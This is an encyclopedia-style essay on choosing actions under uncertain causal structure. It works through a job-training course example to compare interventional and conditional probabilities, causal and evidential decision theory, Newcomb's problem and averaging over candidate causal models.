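# Decision-making under unknown causal structure and learned world models

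## Causes, observations and interventions

Decision-making under unknown causal structure is the problem of choosing an action without knowing for certain what causes what. For example, someone considering a training course wants to know whether it would help them find work. Even if past records show that people who took the course found work more often, the course may not be the reason, because those people may have differed from the rest to begin with. The problem lies between causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, and decision theory, the study of rational choice. It also matters for artificial intelligence, where many agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment changes when the agent acts.

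A variable can predict an outcome well even when changing it would not affect that outcome. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but holding up the needle does not affect the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics that distinguishes prediction from action. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, notes that an agent who confused the two would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely.

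### Causal graphs and causal models

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from direct causes to their effects, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Education and motivation (L) influence who enrols (X) and who later finds work (Y), and enrolment may also affect work. The graph therefore has the arrows L → X, L → Y and X → Y. A variable's parents are its direct causes, so the parents of Y are L and X. The causal structure is the graph without any probabilities.

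The stronger assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows. Leaving out X → Y means assuming that enrolment has no direct effect on employment, while drawing it only allows for a possible effect.

A causal model consists of a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(L, X, Y) = P(L) · P(X | L) · P(Y | L, X)

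For variables V₁, …, Vₙ, with paᵢ for the values of the parents of Vᵢ, the general form is P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ). This is ordinary probability, and every joint distribution of three variables factorises in the way just shown, whatever the causes are. The product has causal meaning only if we add a claim about what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable.

### Interventions and the truncated factorisation formula

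An intervention, in symbols do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the training programme, this would mean that officials decide who attends, and people no longer sign up for themselves. On the graph, every arrow into X disappears and all the others stay. In the product, the factor P(X | L) drops out, and x takes the place of X wherever X appears as a parent:

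P(L, Y | do(X = x)) = P(L) · P(Y | L, X = x)

The general rule for finding P(v | do(X = x)) is the truncated factorisation formula. The probability is the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all the variables except X if X equals x in v, and zero otherwise. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a network of probabilities as causal if the formula gives the right result for every possible intervention. The statistician James Robins published the formula in 1986 as the "g-formula". Others later found it independently, according to Wang and colleagues, which is why the literature has several names for it.

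The formula assumes modularity, which means that forcing one variable to a value leaves the mechanisms behind all the others unchanged. This assumption can fail, and Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes how patients behave or report their outcomes. It might also fail for a training programme if employers stopped valuing the certificate once officials gave places to everybody.

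### Why P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)) can differ

Summing over L gives the chance of employment under an intervention, which can then stand beside the chance of employment among people who happened to have X = x:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₗ P(L = l) · P(Y | X = x, L = l)

P(Y | X = x) = Σₗ P(L = l | X = x) · P(Y | X = x, L = l)

The last factor is the same in both lines, so only the weights differ. An intervention applies to the entire population, so its weights are the mix of education and motivation in that population, whereas the weights for an observation of X = x are the mix among the people who ended up with that value. If motivated people enrol more often, the observed success rate of the course partly reflects their motivation. If enrolment is independent of L, the two sets of weights are equal, and so are the two probabilities.

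The gap between observation and intervention can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, and in 95% of them. A certain drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with hypertension and usually withhold it from others, so most of the patients who take it are resistant and already have good prospects. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it.

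### Hidden common causes and identifiability

A hidden common cause, or confounder, is an unrecorded variable that influences both an action and its apparent outcome. In the drug example, resistance is the confounder because it affects both who receives the drug, through hypertension, and who survives.

Analysts can sometimes calculate a treatment's effect despite a hidden common cause. Here resistance affects the prescription only through hypertension, which doctors can record. An analyst who knows the graph can therefore use a method called adjustment to calculate, without an experiment, what the survival rate would be if everybody took the drug. The analyst finds the survival rates of treated patients with and without hypertension, then weights each rate by that group's share of the whole population. Hypertension affects 23.75% of the population, and all treated patients who have it survive.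 About 1.64% of treated patients without it survive. The overall survival rate would therefore be 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, or 0.25.

An effect is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. If the assumption is a particular graph, every causal model that has that graph and reproduces the data must give the same value of P(Y | do(X = x)). Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, developed a method for deciding from a diagram whether an effect is identifiable. The method grew into the do-calculus, three rules for turning expressions with do( ) into expressions without it. Other researchers later proved the rules complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph, some sequence of the rules will produce an expression for it without do( ).

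When the data include every common cause and the graph is known, the truncated factorisation formula gives every causal effect. With hidden common causes, knowing the graph may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models generate identical observational data, but the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other.

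### Markov equivalence

We have assumed so far that the graph is known. Suppose instead that no variables are hidden but the directions of the arrows are unknown. Observational data provide evidence about the graph mainly through conditional independences, where one variable carries no further information about another once a third is known. Different graphs can imply the same conditional independences. In both the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C, A and C are independent given B, and neither graph implies any other independence. The set of all graphs that imply the same conditional independences is called a Markov equivalence class. Observational data alone cannot distinguish between its members without further assumptions.

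This matters because equivalent graphs can imply different results for the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reversal, Y → Z → X. The first variable in each chain is a fair coin flip, and each later variable copies the one before it, with some chance of error. If that chance is 0.1 at every step, both chains produce exactly the same distribution of data. Setting X to 1 in the original chain makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 (both copies correct, or both wrong). In the reversed chain, X is the last variable, so setting it doesn't affect Y, and the probability that Y equals 1 stays at 0.5.

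Some extra assumptions restrict the mathematical form of the relations between variables, and the right restriction makes it possible to tell equivalent graphs apart. A weaker and very common assumption is faithfulness, which holds that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from two effects that happen to cancel out. Faithfulness helps identify an equivalence class from data, but not a single graph within it. It can also mislead when the sample is limited, because a near-cancellation is easy to mistake for an independence. Exact cancellation has probability zero under natural ways of drawing a model's probabilities at random, but Wang and colleagues point out that near-cancellations can make up a substantial share of the possibilities.

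### Pearl's hierarchy

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, P(y | x). *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop noticing that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, given what did happen.

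Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues repeat an example that separates them. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Before the flip, heads and tails were equally good guesses, so the effect of choosing one over the other was zero. Given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won, so the counterfactual difference is $10,000. An agent choosing what to do next is in the same position as you were before the flip, so it needs interventional probabilities.

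Each level requires a richer model than the one below it, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains. Association requires only a Bayesian network, a graph with probabilities and no causal reading. Interventions require a causal Bayesian network, a causal model in the sense used above. Counterfactuals require a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of random background factors. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one level leaves some questions at a higher level undetermined.

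### Expected utility and world models

To compare actions, an agent needs to value outcomes as well as predict them. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. For an action do(X = x) with outcomes y, Pearl puts the interventional probabilities in the average:

EU(x) = Σᵧ P(y | do(X = x)) · U(y)

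This is interventional expected utility, the quantity that the standard decision rule maximises.

In work on AI agents, the probabilities usually come from a world model, written as a transition function P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state of the environment, a is the agent's action and s′ is the next state. An agent can predict where a series of actions might lead by applying the function repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in. For planning, a has to mean do(a). If the function is learned from records of how others behaved, it may instead describe which states tended to follow an action in those records. Those probabilities differ from the ones needed for planning whenever a hidden common cause affects both the action and the next state.

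### The course example

Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Let X = 1 if a person takes the course and X = 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if they are later employed. The records cover so many people that sampling error does not matter. Half of the people took the course, so P(X = 1) = 0.5. Of those who took it, 80% were later employed, compared with 40% of those who did not, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.4. The overall employment rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

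In structure A, the course causes employment and there is no hidden common cause. The graph is X → Y, and the model is P(X) · P(Y | X). An intervention on X removes the factor P(X) and leaves P(Y | X = x). So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4, the same as the observed rates.

In structure B, the course has no effect on employment. A hidden trait H, such as persistence, makes people more likely both to take the course and to find work, so the graph is X ← H → Y and the model is P(H) · P(X | H) · P(Y | H). Suppose that half of the population has the trait. Suppose also that 90% of people with the trait take the course and 85% find work, compared with 10% and 35% of people without it. Half of the population then takes the course, as in the records. Of those who take it, 90% have the trait, so their employment rate is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. Of those who don't,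 10% have the trait, so their rate is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4.

Intervening on X removes the factor P(X | H) and leaves P(H) · P(Y | H), which does not contain X. The chance of employment is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.6, whether X is set to 1 or 0. Other numbers for the trait would also reproduce the records, and they would all give 0.6, because intervening on something that does not cause Y leaves Y at its overall rate.

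| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 \| X = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two structures give the same probability to every combination of X and Y, so they fit the records equally well. More records of the same kind would not distinguish them, but recording the trait would, because under structure B people with the same trait find work equally often with or without the course. This problem differs slightly from Markov equivalence, which concerns graphs over the same variables. The Markov equivalent of X → Y is Y → X, which the order of events rules out because employment comes after the course.

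A and B are also not the only possibilities, since the course might help somewhat while the trait accounts for the rest. Without assumptions about hidden causes, we can conclude from the records only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.4 and 0.9. The 40% of the population who took the course and found work would still find work if everyone had to take it, and anywhere from none to all of the half who stayed away might find work. The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.2 and 0.7. Considering only A and B keeps the arithmetic easy while preserving the structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which causal graph is true.

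Employment is worth 100 to the person deciding, and the course costs 15 in the same units. Taking the course and finding work is therefore worth 85, and finding work without it is worth 100. Taking the course and staying unemployed is worth −15, and staying unemployed without it is worth 0.

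## Choosing when the causal model is known

An agent that knows the causal model can calculate P(c | do(a)) for every available action a and every outcome c. Under the standard rule, it then chooses the action with the highest interventional expected utility:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_c P(c | do(a)) · u(c)

Here u(c) is the utility of outcome c, and argmax means the action for which the sum is largest.

In the course example, an outcome records whether the person finds work and whether they paid for the course. If enrolling gives a chance p of employment, it is worth 85p − 15(1 − p), or 100p − 15. If not enrolling gives a chance q, it is worth 100q. So the course is worth its price only if it raises the chance of employment by more than 0.15.

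Someone who takes the chances straight from the records uses 0.8 and 0.4, and gets 65 for enrolling against 40 for staying away. In structure A those are also the interventional probabilities. In structure B both chances are 0.6, and the order reverses:

| Probabilities used | Enrol | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, from the records | 65 | 40 |
| Interventional, structure A | 65 | 40 |
| Interventional, structure B | 45 | 60 |

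A person in structure B who relies on the records pays for a course that does nothing and ends up 15 worse off on average.

### From counterfactuals to interventions

The rule belongs to causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge acts by their effects. Its rival, evidential decision theory, uses the ordinary conditional probability P(c | a), so an act is good to the extent that learning you had done it would be good news. Both theories make the probability of an outcome depend on the act, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists take that dependence to be causal and not merely evidential.

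Early causal decision theorists wrote the rule without do( ). The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested the formula

u(a) = Σₓ P(a □→ x) · u(x)

where a □→ x is a counterfactual conditional: if the agent did a, x would happen. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this into a full theory. The formula differs from the evidential one because the probability of a conditional can differ from a conditional probability, as David Lewis proved in 1976. In structure B, the probability of "if this person enrolled, they would find work" is 0.6, although P(work | enrolled) is 0.8.

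Gibbard and Harper illustrated the difference with a story about King David, who wants to send for another man's wife but fears a revolt. He has read that kings without charisma tend to act unjustly and to face successful revolts. The unjust acts do not cause the revolts, and a king cannot change his charisma. Sending for her would be evidence that he lacks charisma, which is bad news, but it would not make a revolt more likely to succeed. The graph has the same shape as structure B, with charisma in place of the hidden trait.

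Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory averages over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. In James Joyce's 1999 version, the agent holds its causal beliefs fixed and picks the act most likely to produce what it wants. Most philosophers regard these versions as equivalent, though Vassend notes in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) that Pearl is less sure.

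Stalnaker's formula uses the probability of a counterfactual but gives no practical way to find it. Lewis relied on the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Pearl objects that people may judge similarity differently, and that no human brain could search so many worlds for the closest. He replaces P(a □→ x) with P(x | do(a)), which an agent can calculate from a causal model.

Pearl also gives a medical example in which doctors who rely on conditional probabilities would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose gender they did not know. This can happen if the drug helps both groups but the group with worse prospects takes it more often, because the drug then looks harmful in the combined figures.

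### The causal von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

We still need a reason to multiply probabilities by utilities at all. The usual one is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it places four conditions on an agent's preferences among them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
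- Transitivity: an agent that prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability could not offset it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The theorem states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u.

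Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, present a causal version. Suppose the agent knows the causal model G that connects its actions to their consequences. Its preferences then satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions if and only if it prefers a to b exactly when

Σ_c P_G(c | do(a)) · u(c) ≥ Σ_c P_G(c | do(b)) · u(c)

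They attribute the result to Pearl, who took the utility function as given and regarded maximising its expected value as common sense. Their contribution is the claim that Pearl's rule counts as a causal von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

This seems to add little, if anything, to the classical theorem. The agent uses the causal model only to find P(c | do(a)). Once it knows these probabilities, each action is a lottery. Enrolling in structure B, for instance, is a 60% chance of having a job and a bill for the course, and a 40% chance of having only the bill. The classical theorem already covers choices between such lotteries, and the causal formula follows by substitution.

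The theorem also gives no reason to describe an action by P(c | do(a)) rather than P(c | a). If we use P(c | a), the same argument produces the evidential formula. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues write that the classical theorems have no built-in causal interpretation and therefore rely on associative information. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem works with probabilities from any source.

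The four conditions apply to preferences over every lottery, including mixtures that no available action would produce. A person choosing whether to enrol faces only two lotteries, and a preference between two different lotteries is compatible with many utility functions. The "if and only if" holds only if the agent has preferences over a much wider range of lotteries than its actions can produce.

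A theorem by Halpern and Piermont (2024) derives the causal model from a decision-maker's preferences among interventions instead of assuming that the model is known. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, Halpern and Piermont can construct a causal model, a probability distribution over the external factors that the model leaves uncertain, and a utility function, such that the person prefers whichever intervention has the higher expected utility. The causal model describes what the person believes about causes, and those beliefs could be wrong.

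### What the rule presupposes

The rule leads to good choices only if several assumptions hold. The model must contain the right variables. Someone who leaves the hidden trait out of structure B, and assumes that nothing else affects both enrolment and work, will wrongly conclude that the course raises the chance of employment by 0.4. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, which they define to mean that no variable in the model has a cause outside it. The more usual definition rules out only hidden common causes, which is enough to avoid this mistake. The outcome variables must also cover everything the agent cares about. If the course took up evenings that the person values, 15 would understate its cost.

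The graph and its probabilities also have to be right, although small errors in the probabilities may not matter. In structure A, the course raises the chance of employment by 0.4, and underestimating that effect by less than 0.25 would not change the best choice. Confusing A with B changes the choice even when the recorded numbers are exact.

The mechanisms must also stay the same when the agent acts. This modularity assumption is more likely to hold when one person enrols than when a government scheme enrols everybody. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues treat causal sufficiency and unchanged mechanisms as axioms, to be accepted "without questioning".

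An agent does not always need a full causal model. The rule uses only the probabilities P(c | do(a)) for the available actions, and a randomised trial of the course could estimate these directly, without a causal graph. But the trial would have to measure the relevant outcomes, and the mechanisms would have to be the same for the person deciding as for the people in the trial.

The remaining assumption is that choosing an action corresponds to intervening on a variable of the true causal model. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues state this as an axiom when they turn to unknown causal models, but the formula for a known model depends on it just as much. They cite psychological research in which people think of their choices as interventions. That is evidence about how people see their choices, but a choice could still have causes that also affect its outcome.

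### Graphs and equations

Some philosophers doubt that a graph with probabilities is always enough. Wu (2020), in *Structural Decision Theory*, argues that analysing interventions on a causal Bayesian network suits some realistic decisions badly, namely those that involve a mixture of causal mechanisms. Wu recommends structural causal models instead. An agent can calculate expected utility from the equations of such a model by going through the possible background factors b one at a time. For each b it solves the equations with the action forced to a, which gives an outcome c(a, b), and it then averages:

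EU(a) = Σ_b P(b) · u(c(a, b))

If the agent has no evidence about its own background factors, the equations give the same answer as the graph, since they imply the interventional probabilities. Evidence about those factors can make the two answers differ. Suppose that half the population find work exactly when they take the course and the other half exactly when they don't, perhaps because their likely employers dislike the certificate. A graph containing only X and Y gives a 0.5 chance of employment either way, so enrolling is worth 35 and not enrolling is worth 50. Now suppose that someone took the course for an earlier job search, found work, and is looking again. If people stay in the same half, the equations imply that this person will find work only by taking the course, so enrolling is worth 85 and not enrolling is worth 0.

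We can fix the graph by adding a variable for the two halves and connecting it to both job searches, so examples like this one don't refute the interventional rule. But they show that interventional probabilities can be correct for a population and still be the wrong ones for an individual who knows more.

### Newcomb's problem

The assumption that acting is intervening has caused the longest dispute. It centres on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

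With conditional probabilities, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

A causal decision theorist reasons that the boxes are already full or empty. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Your choice cannot change p, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 · p and taking both is worth $1,000 more. In the causal graph, some feature of your psychology influences both your choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. The operation do(choice) removes the arrow from your psychology to your choice, which also removes the correlation between your choice and the prediction.

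This again has structure B. Enrolling to get evidence that you are persistent seems plainly silly, and a defender of the causal rule can argue that giving up $1,000 is silly for the same reason. Newcomb's problem feels harder because people who take one box nearly always leave richer than those who take both. Philosophers still disagree about it.

The same pattern can arise without a superhuman predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The players are isolated, but their choices are correlated. If your cooperating is good evidence that the other player will too, conditional probabilities favour cooperating, but causal probabilities favour not cooperating because your choice doesn't affect the other player's.

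### Whether an act is an intervention

Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of this debate is misplaced. On their account, both sides can use the same norm of maximising expected utility with conditional probabilities. They disagree about whether to condition on the event E that the agent performs the act, or on an event I, an action from outside the usual causes that brings E about.

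In structure B, their proposal adds a variable I to the graph, with an arrow into X. The variable is independent of the trait. It can be off, so that the trait influences enrolment as before, or it can force the person to enrol or stay away. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8, as in the records, while P(Y = 1 | I = enrol) is 0.6, the same as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Wolfgang Schwarz explains the independence with an experiment whose participants take a treatment because the researchers pay them to. The payment is unrelated to their general concern for their health, so taking the treatment is no longer evidence of that concern.

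In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues that, in general, probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. If so, the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two camps. If an agent regards itself as intervening, it conditions on I and gets the causal answer, which is 45 for enrolling and 60 for staying away. If it regards its choice as a product of the usual causes, it conditions on X and gets 65 for enrolling and 40 for staying away. Glymour and Meek leave open which way an agent should see itself.

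Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, accepts their framework but argues that the advice is not general enough, because it treats different ways of failing to intervene alike. Suppose someone enrols because of family pressure, and the pressure has no connection with persistence. The choice has ordinary causes, so it is not an intervention. But enrolling under that pressure is no evidence of persistence, so the causal answer is still right.

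Stern also objects that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening. Suppose that the person in structure B is intervening with probability r. A simple weighted average gives 45r + 65(1 − r) for enrolling and 60r + 40(1 − r) for staying away, which are equal at r = 0.625. Below that value, enrolling has the higher average, even though the person is certain that the course has no effect. The average also assumes that r is the same for both options, but enrolling might itself be evidence about whether the person is intervening. Stern argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework to such cases fails, and proposes a more general version of his own interventionist theory.

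Even an agent that is certain it is intervening may not get the causal answer by conditioning on I. The causal Markov condition, a standard axiom of causal modelling, implies that an intervention is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't affect. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that this independence can fail if the agent has "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about something causally downstream. For example, the course and the trait might both help people find work, and a reliable crystal ball might have shown you in a job. The trait then becomes less likely if you enrol, because the course partly explains the job, and more likely if you don't. Your intervention is therefore evidence about a trait it cannot affect. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock also uses graphical models to analyse decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.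 Such cases are far-fetched, but they show that treating acts as interventions does not by itself make the two theories agree.

Another difficulty is choosing which variable to set. A forum post titled *Decision theory* compares an agent that sets its action with one that sets its "innards", the circuitry between its inputs and outputs. In Newcomb's problem, setting the action leaves the contents of the opaque box unchanged. If the predictor has examined the circuitry, setting the circuitry also changes the prediction, so taking one box yields more money. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box, because an adequate model has to represent how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act.

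Structural causal models show how to calculate the effect of do(X = x) in a given model, which filled a real gap in earlier decision theories. But they cannot determine whether a particular choice is an instance of do(X = x), because that depends on how the choice came about. Pearl's claim that these models have settled the debate between causal and evidential decision theory therefore seems too strong.

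Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, exploits this gap in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true, so a causal decision theorist takes it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas she is certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

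The bet's payout depends on the causes of Suzie's choice, but do(Bet 1) deletes the arrow from those causes to the choice. I find it hard to deny that evaluating the bet this way leads her to choose badly.

 Ordinary decisions rarely have this feature, though: nobody pays the person considering the course according to why they enrolled.

### Whether evidential reasoning can imitate causal reasoning

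Evidential decision theorists have a good reply to examples like structure B. They can agree that staying away is the better choice and say that the mistake was to condition on too little. Vassend illustrates the reply with an imaginary gene that causes both smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so a naive evidential reasoner who enjoys smoking gives it up needlessly. But among people with the gene, smokers and non-smokers have the same cancer rate, and the same is true among people without it. A more sophisticated reasoner conditions on the gene and keeps smoking.

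The same method works for the course. If the person knows they have the trait, their chance of work is 0.85 whether or not they enrol, so enrolling is worth 70 and staying away is worth 85. If they know they lack it, enrolling is worth 20 and staying away is worth 35. Staying away is better by 15 in both cases, which matches the causal answer.

The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed the "tickle defence" for cases where people don't know whether they have the relevant gene or trait. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, a smoker can notice the craving and condition on it. The decision to smoke then carries no further information about the gene. Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed that the agent in Newcomb's problem condition on having already decided.

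Vassend argues that this strategy has a limit, using an example without a predictor. Your computer works well but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. It seems best to leave the computer alone, because doing so will not change how likely it is to work, while tampering will make it less likely to work.

His formal version has three two-valued variables, with arrows U → X, U → E and X → E. The good outcome E₁ occurs exactly when U and X match. The two values of U are about equally likely, and X usually matches U without intervention. You can force X to either value or do nothing. Suppose X matches U 90% of the time without intervention. Doing nothing then gives E₁ with probability 0.9. Forcing X to either value breaks its dependence on U and lowers the probability to about 0.5.

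Vassend claims that supposing you do nothing leaves your probability of E₁ unchanged, and that supposing you interfere lowers it. He argues that these claims cannot both be true in evidential decision theory. The conflict is easiest to see if you assign some probability to each of the three acts, although his argument does not assume that you do. Your overall probability of E₁ is then a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If it is 0.9 given inaction and 0.5 given interference, the average must be below 0.9, so supposing you do nothing raises it. Conditioning on confounders doesn't remove the conflict. In causal decision theory, doing nothing leaves the original distribution in place, and both claims hold.

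An evidential decision theorist can answer that the theory still recommends the right choice, because it compares 0.9 with 0.5 and favours leaving the system alone. The theorist has to give up only the claim that inaction leaves the overall probability unchanged, and can explain why that claim is appealing. When we say that the computer will probably work, we usually mean that it will probably work if nobody tampers with it.

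Vassend anticipates the objection that evidential decision theory only has to use conditional probabilities, not explain how people arrive at them. He replies that people often have no precise probabilities and must reason from claims like the two he gives, and that a theory of rational action should both identify the best act and explain why it is best. He also argues that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ.

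The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 in the example came from a causal graph, though the example doesn't show that evidential reasoners choose badly. Conditioning on confounders also requires knowing which variables are confounders. If the course works by improving interview skills, then among people with equally good skills, those who took it would find work no more often than those who didn't. Someone who conditioned on skills would wrongly conclude that the course was useless. An evidential reasoner can avoid this mistake by conditioning only on what they know before they act, but they still need probabilities that apply to someone with that knowledge, and records of enrolment and employment alone do not provide them.

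## Averaging over possible causal models

Someone who knew whether structure A or structure B was true could choose by the rule for a known model. Usually they don't know. The main proposal for this situation is to give each possible causal model a probability, calculate the value of every action within each model, and average the results:

EU(a) = Σ_g P(g) · Σ_c P_g(c | do(a)) · u(c)

Here g is a causal model, P(g) is the agent's probability that g is the true model, and P_g(c | do(a)) is the probability of outcome c under action a if g is true.

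### Dependency hypotheses

Philosophers had this idea before they had causal graphs. It is already present in Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which describe how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. Leaving chance aside, the person considering the course has four of them to think about. They might find work whatever they do, only by enrolling, only by staying away, or not at all. One of these is true, and nothing the person does now can change which. Lewis defines the value of an act as

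U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · V(a, K)

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses and V(a, K) is the value of doing a if K is true.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a similar formula in 1980. In his version, K describes the factors that affect the outcome but that the agent can't influence, such as the hidden trait in structure B. Half of the population has this trait, so enrolling is worth 45 on average (70 or 20) and staying away is worth 60 (85 or 35). The do( ) calculation gave the same values.

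The causal structure also lies outside the agent's influence, so we can include it in K. The person then has three hypotheses: structure A, structure B with the trait, and structure B without it. If p is their probability for structure A, enrolling is worth

65p + 70 · (1 − p)/2 + 20 · (1 − p)/2 = 45 + 20p

Averaging over causal models therefore applies the theories of Lewis and Skyrms more than it competes with them. The graphs add a method that neither philosopher had for calculating the values being averaged.

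### The threshold in the course example

The same calculation for staying away gives 40p + 60(1 − p), or 60 − 20p. The person should enrol only if 45 + 20p is greater than 60 − 20p, which is true when p exceeds 0.375.

| Probability of structure A | Enrol | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.375 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 40 |

The threshold is 15/(15 + 25) = 0.375. It is below one half because enrolling wrongly loses less than staying away wrongly: enrolling when the course is useless wastes 15, while not enrolling when it works gives up 25.

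The calculation has to include the cost of each action. In *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) advise an agent facing a binary outcome to choose the action that makes the desired result most likely. They argue that this action must also have the highest expected utility, which is true when all actions cost the same. In the course example, enrolling makes work more likely for any p above zero, but when p is 0.2, enrolling is worth 49 and not enrolling is worth 56.

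The weights are P(g), the agent's probabilities for the models before it takes its own choice as evidence. An evidential decision theorist would use P(g | a) instead, which can change the answer. Suppose people are more likely to enrol if they have a half-forgotten memory of hearing that the course helped somebody. Enrolling is then evidence for structure A. Suppose also that the probability of A is 0.5 given enrolling and 0.3 given staying away, and that the person thinks there is a 25% chance they will enrol. The overall probability of A, p, is then 0.35. With the conditional weights, enrolling is worth 55 and staying away 54. With p = 0.35 for both options, enrolling is worth 52 and staying away 53. A causal decision theorist can reply that if an inclination to enrol is evidence that the course works, the person should notice the inclination and revise p before choosing.

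### The causal Savage theorem

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities, which an agent doesn't have if it doesn't know the causal model. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with unknown probabilities in 1954. He proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it had probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes, and maximised expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues present a causal version. They take their conditions from a textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who state them differently from Savage:

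- Comparability: some outcome is better than another, and the agent can compare any two bets that pay the better outcome if some event happens and the worse one if it doesn't.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.
- Consistency: a better outcome stays better whatever else happens, and an agent that would rather have a prize depend on event F than on event E considers F at least as likely as E.
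- Standard events: some events have definite numerical probabilities, like the stops of a fair wheel, and for any probability there is such an event that is independent of the matters at hand.
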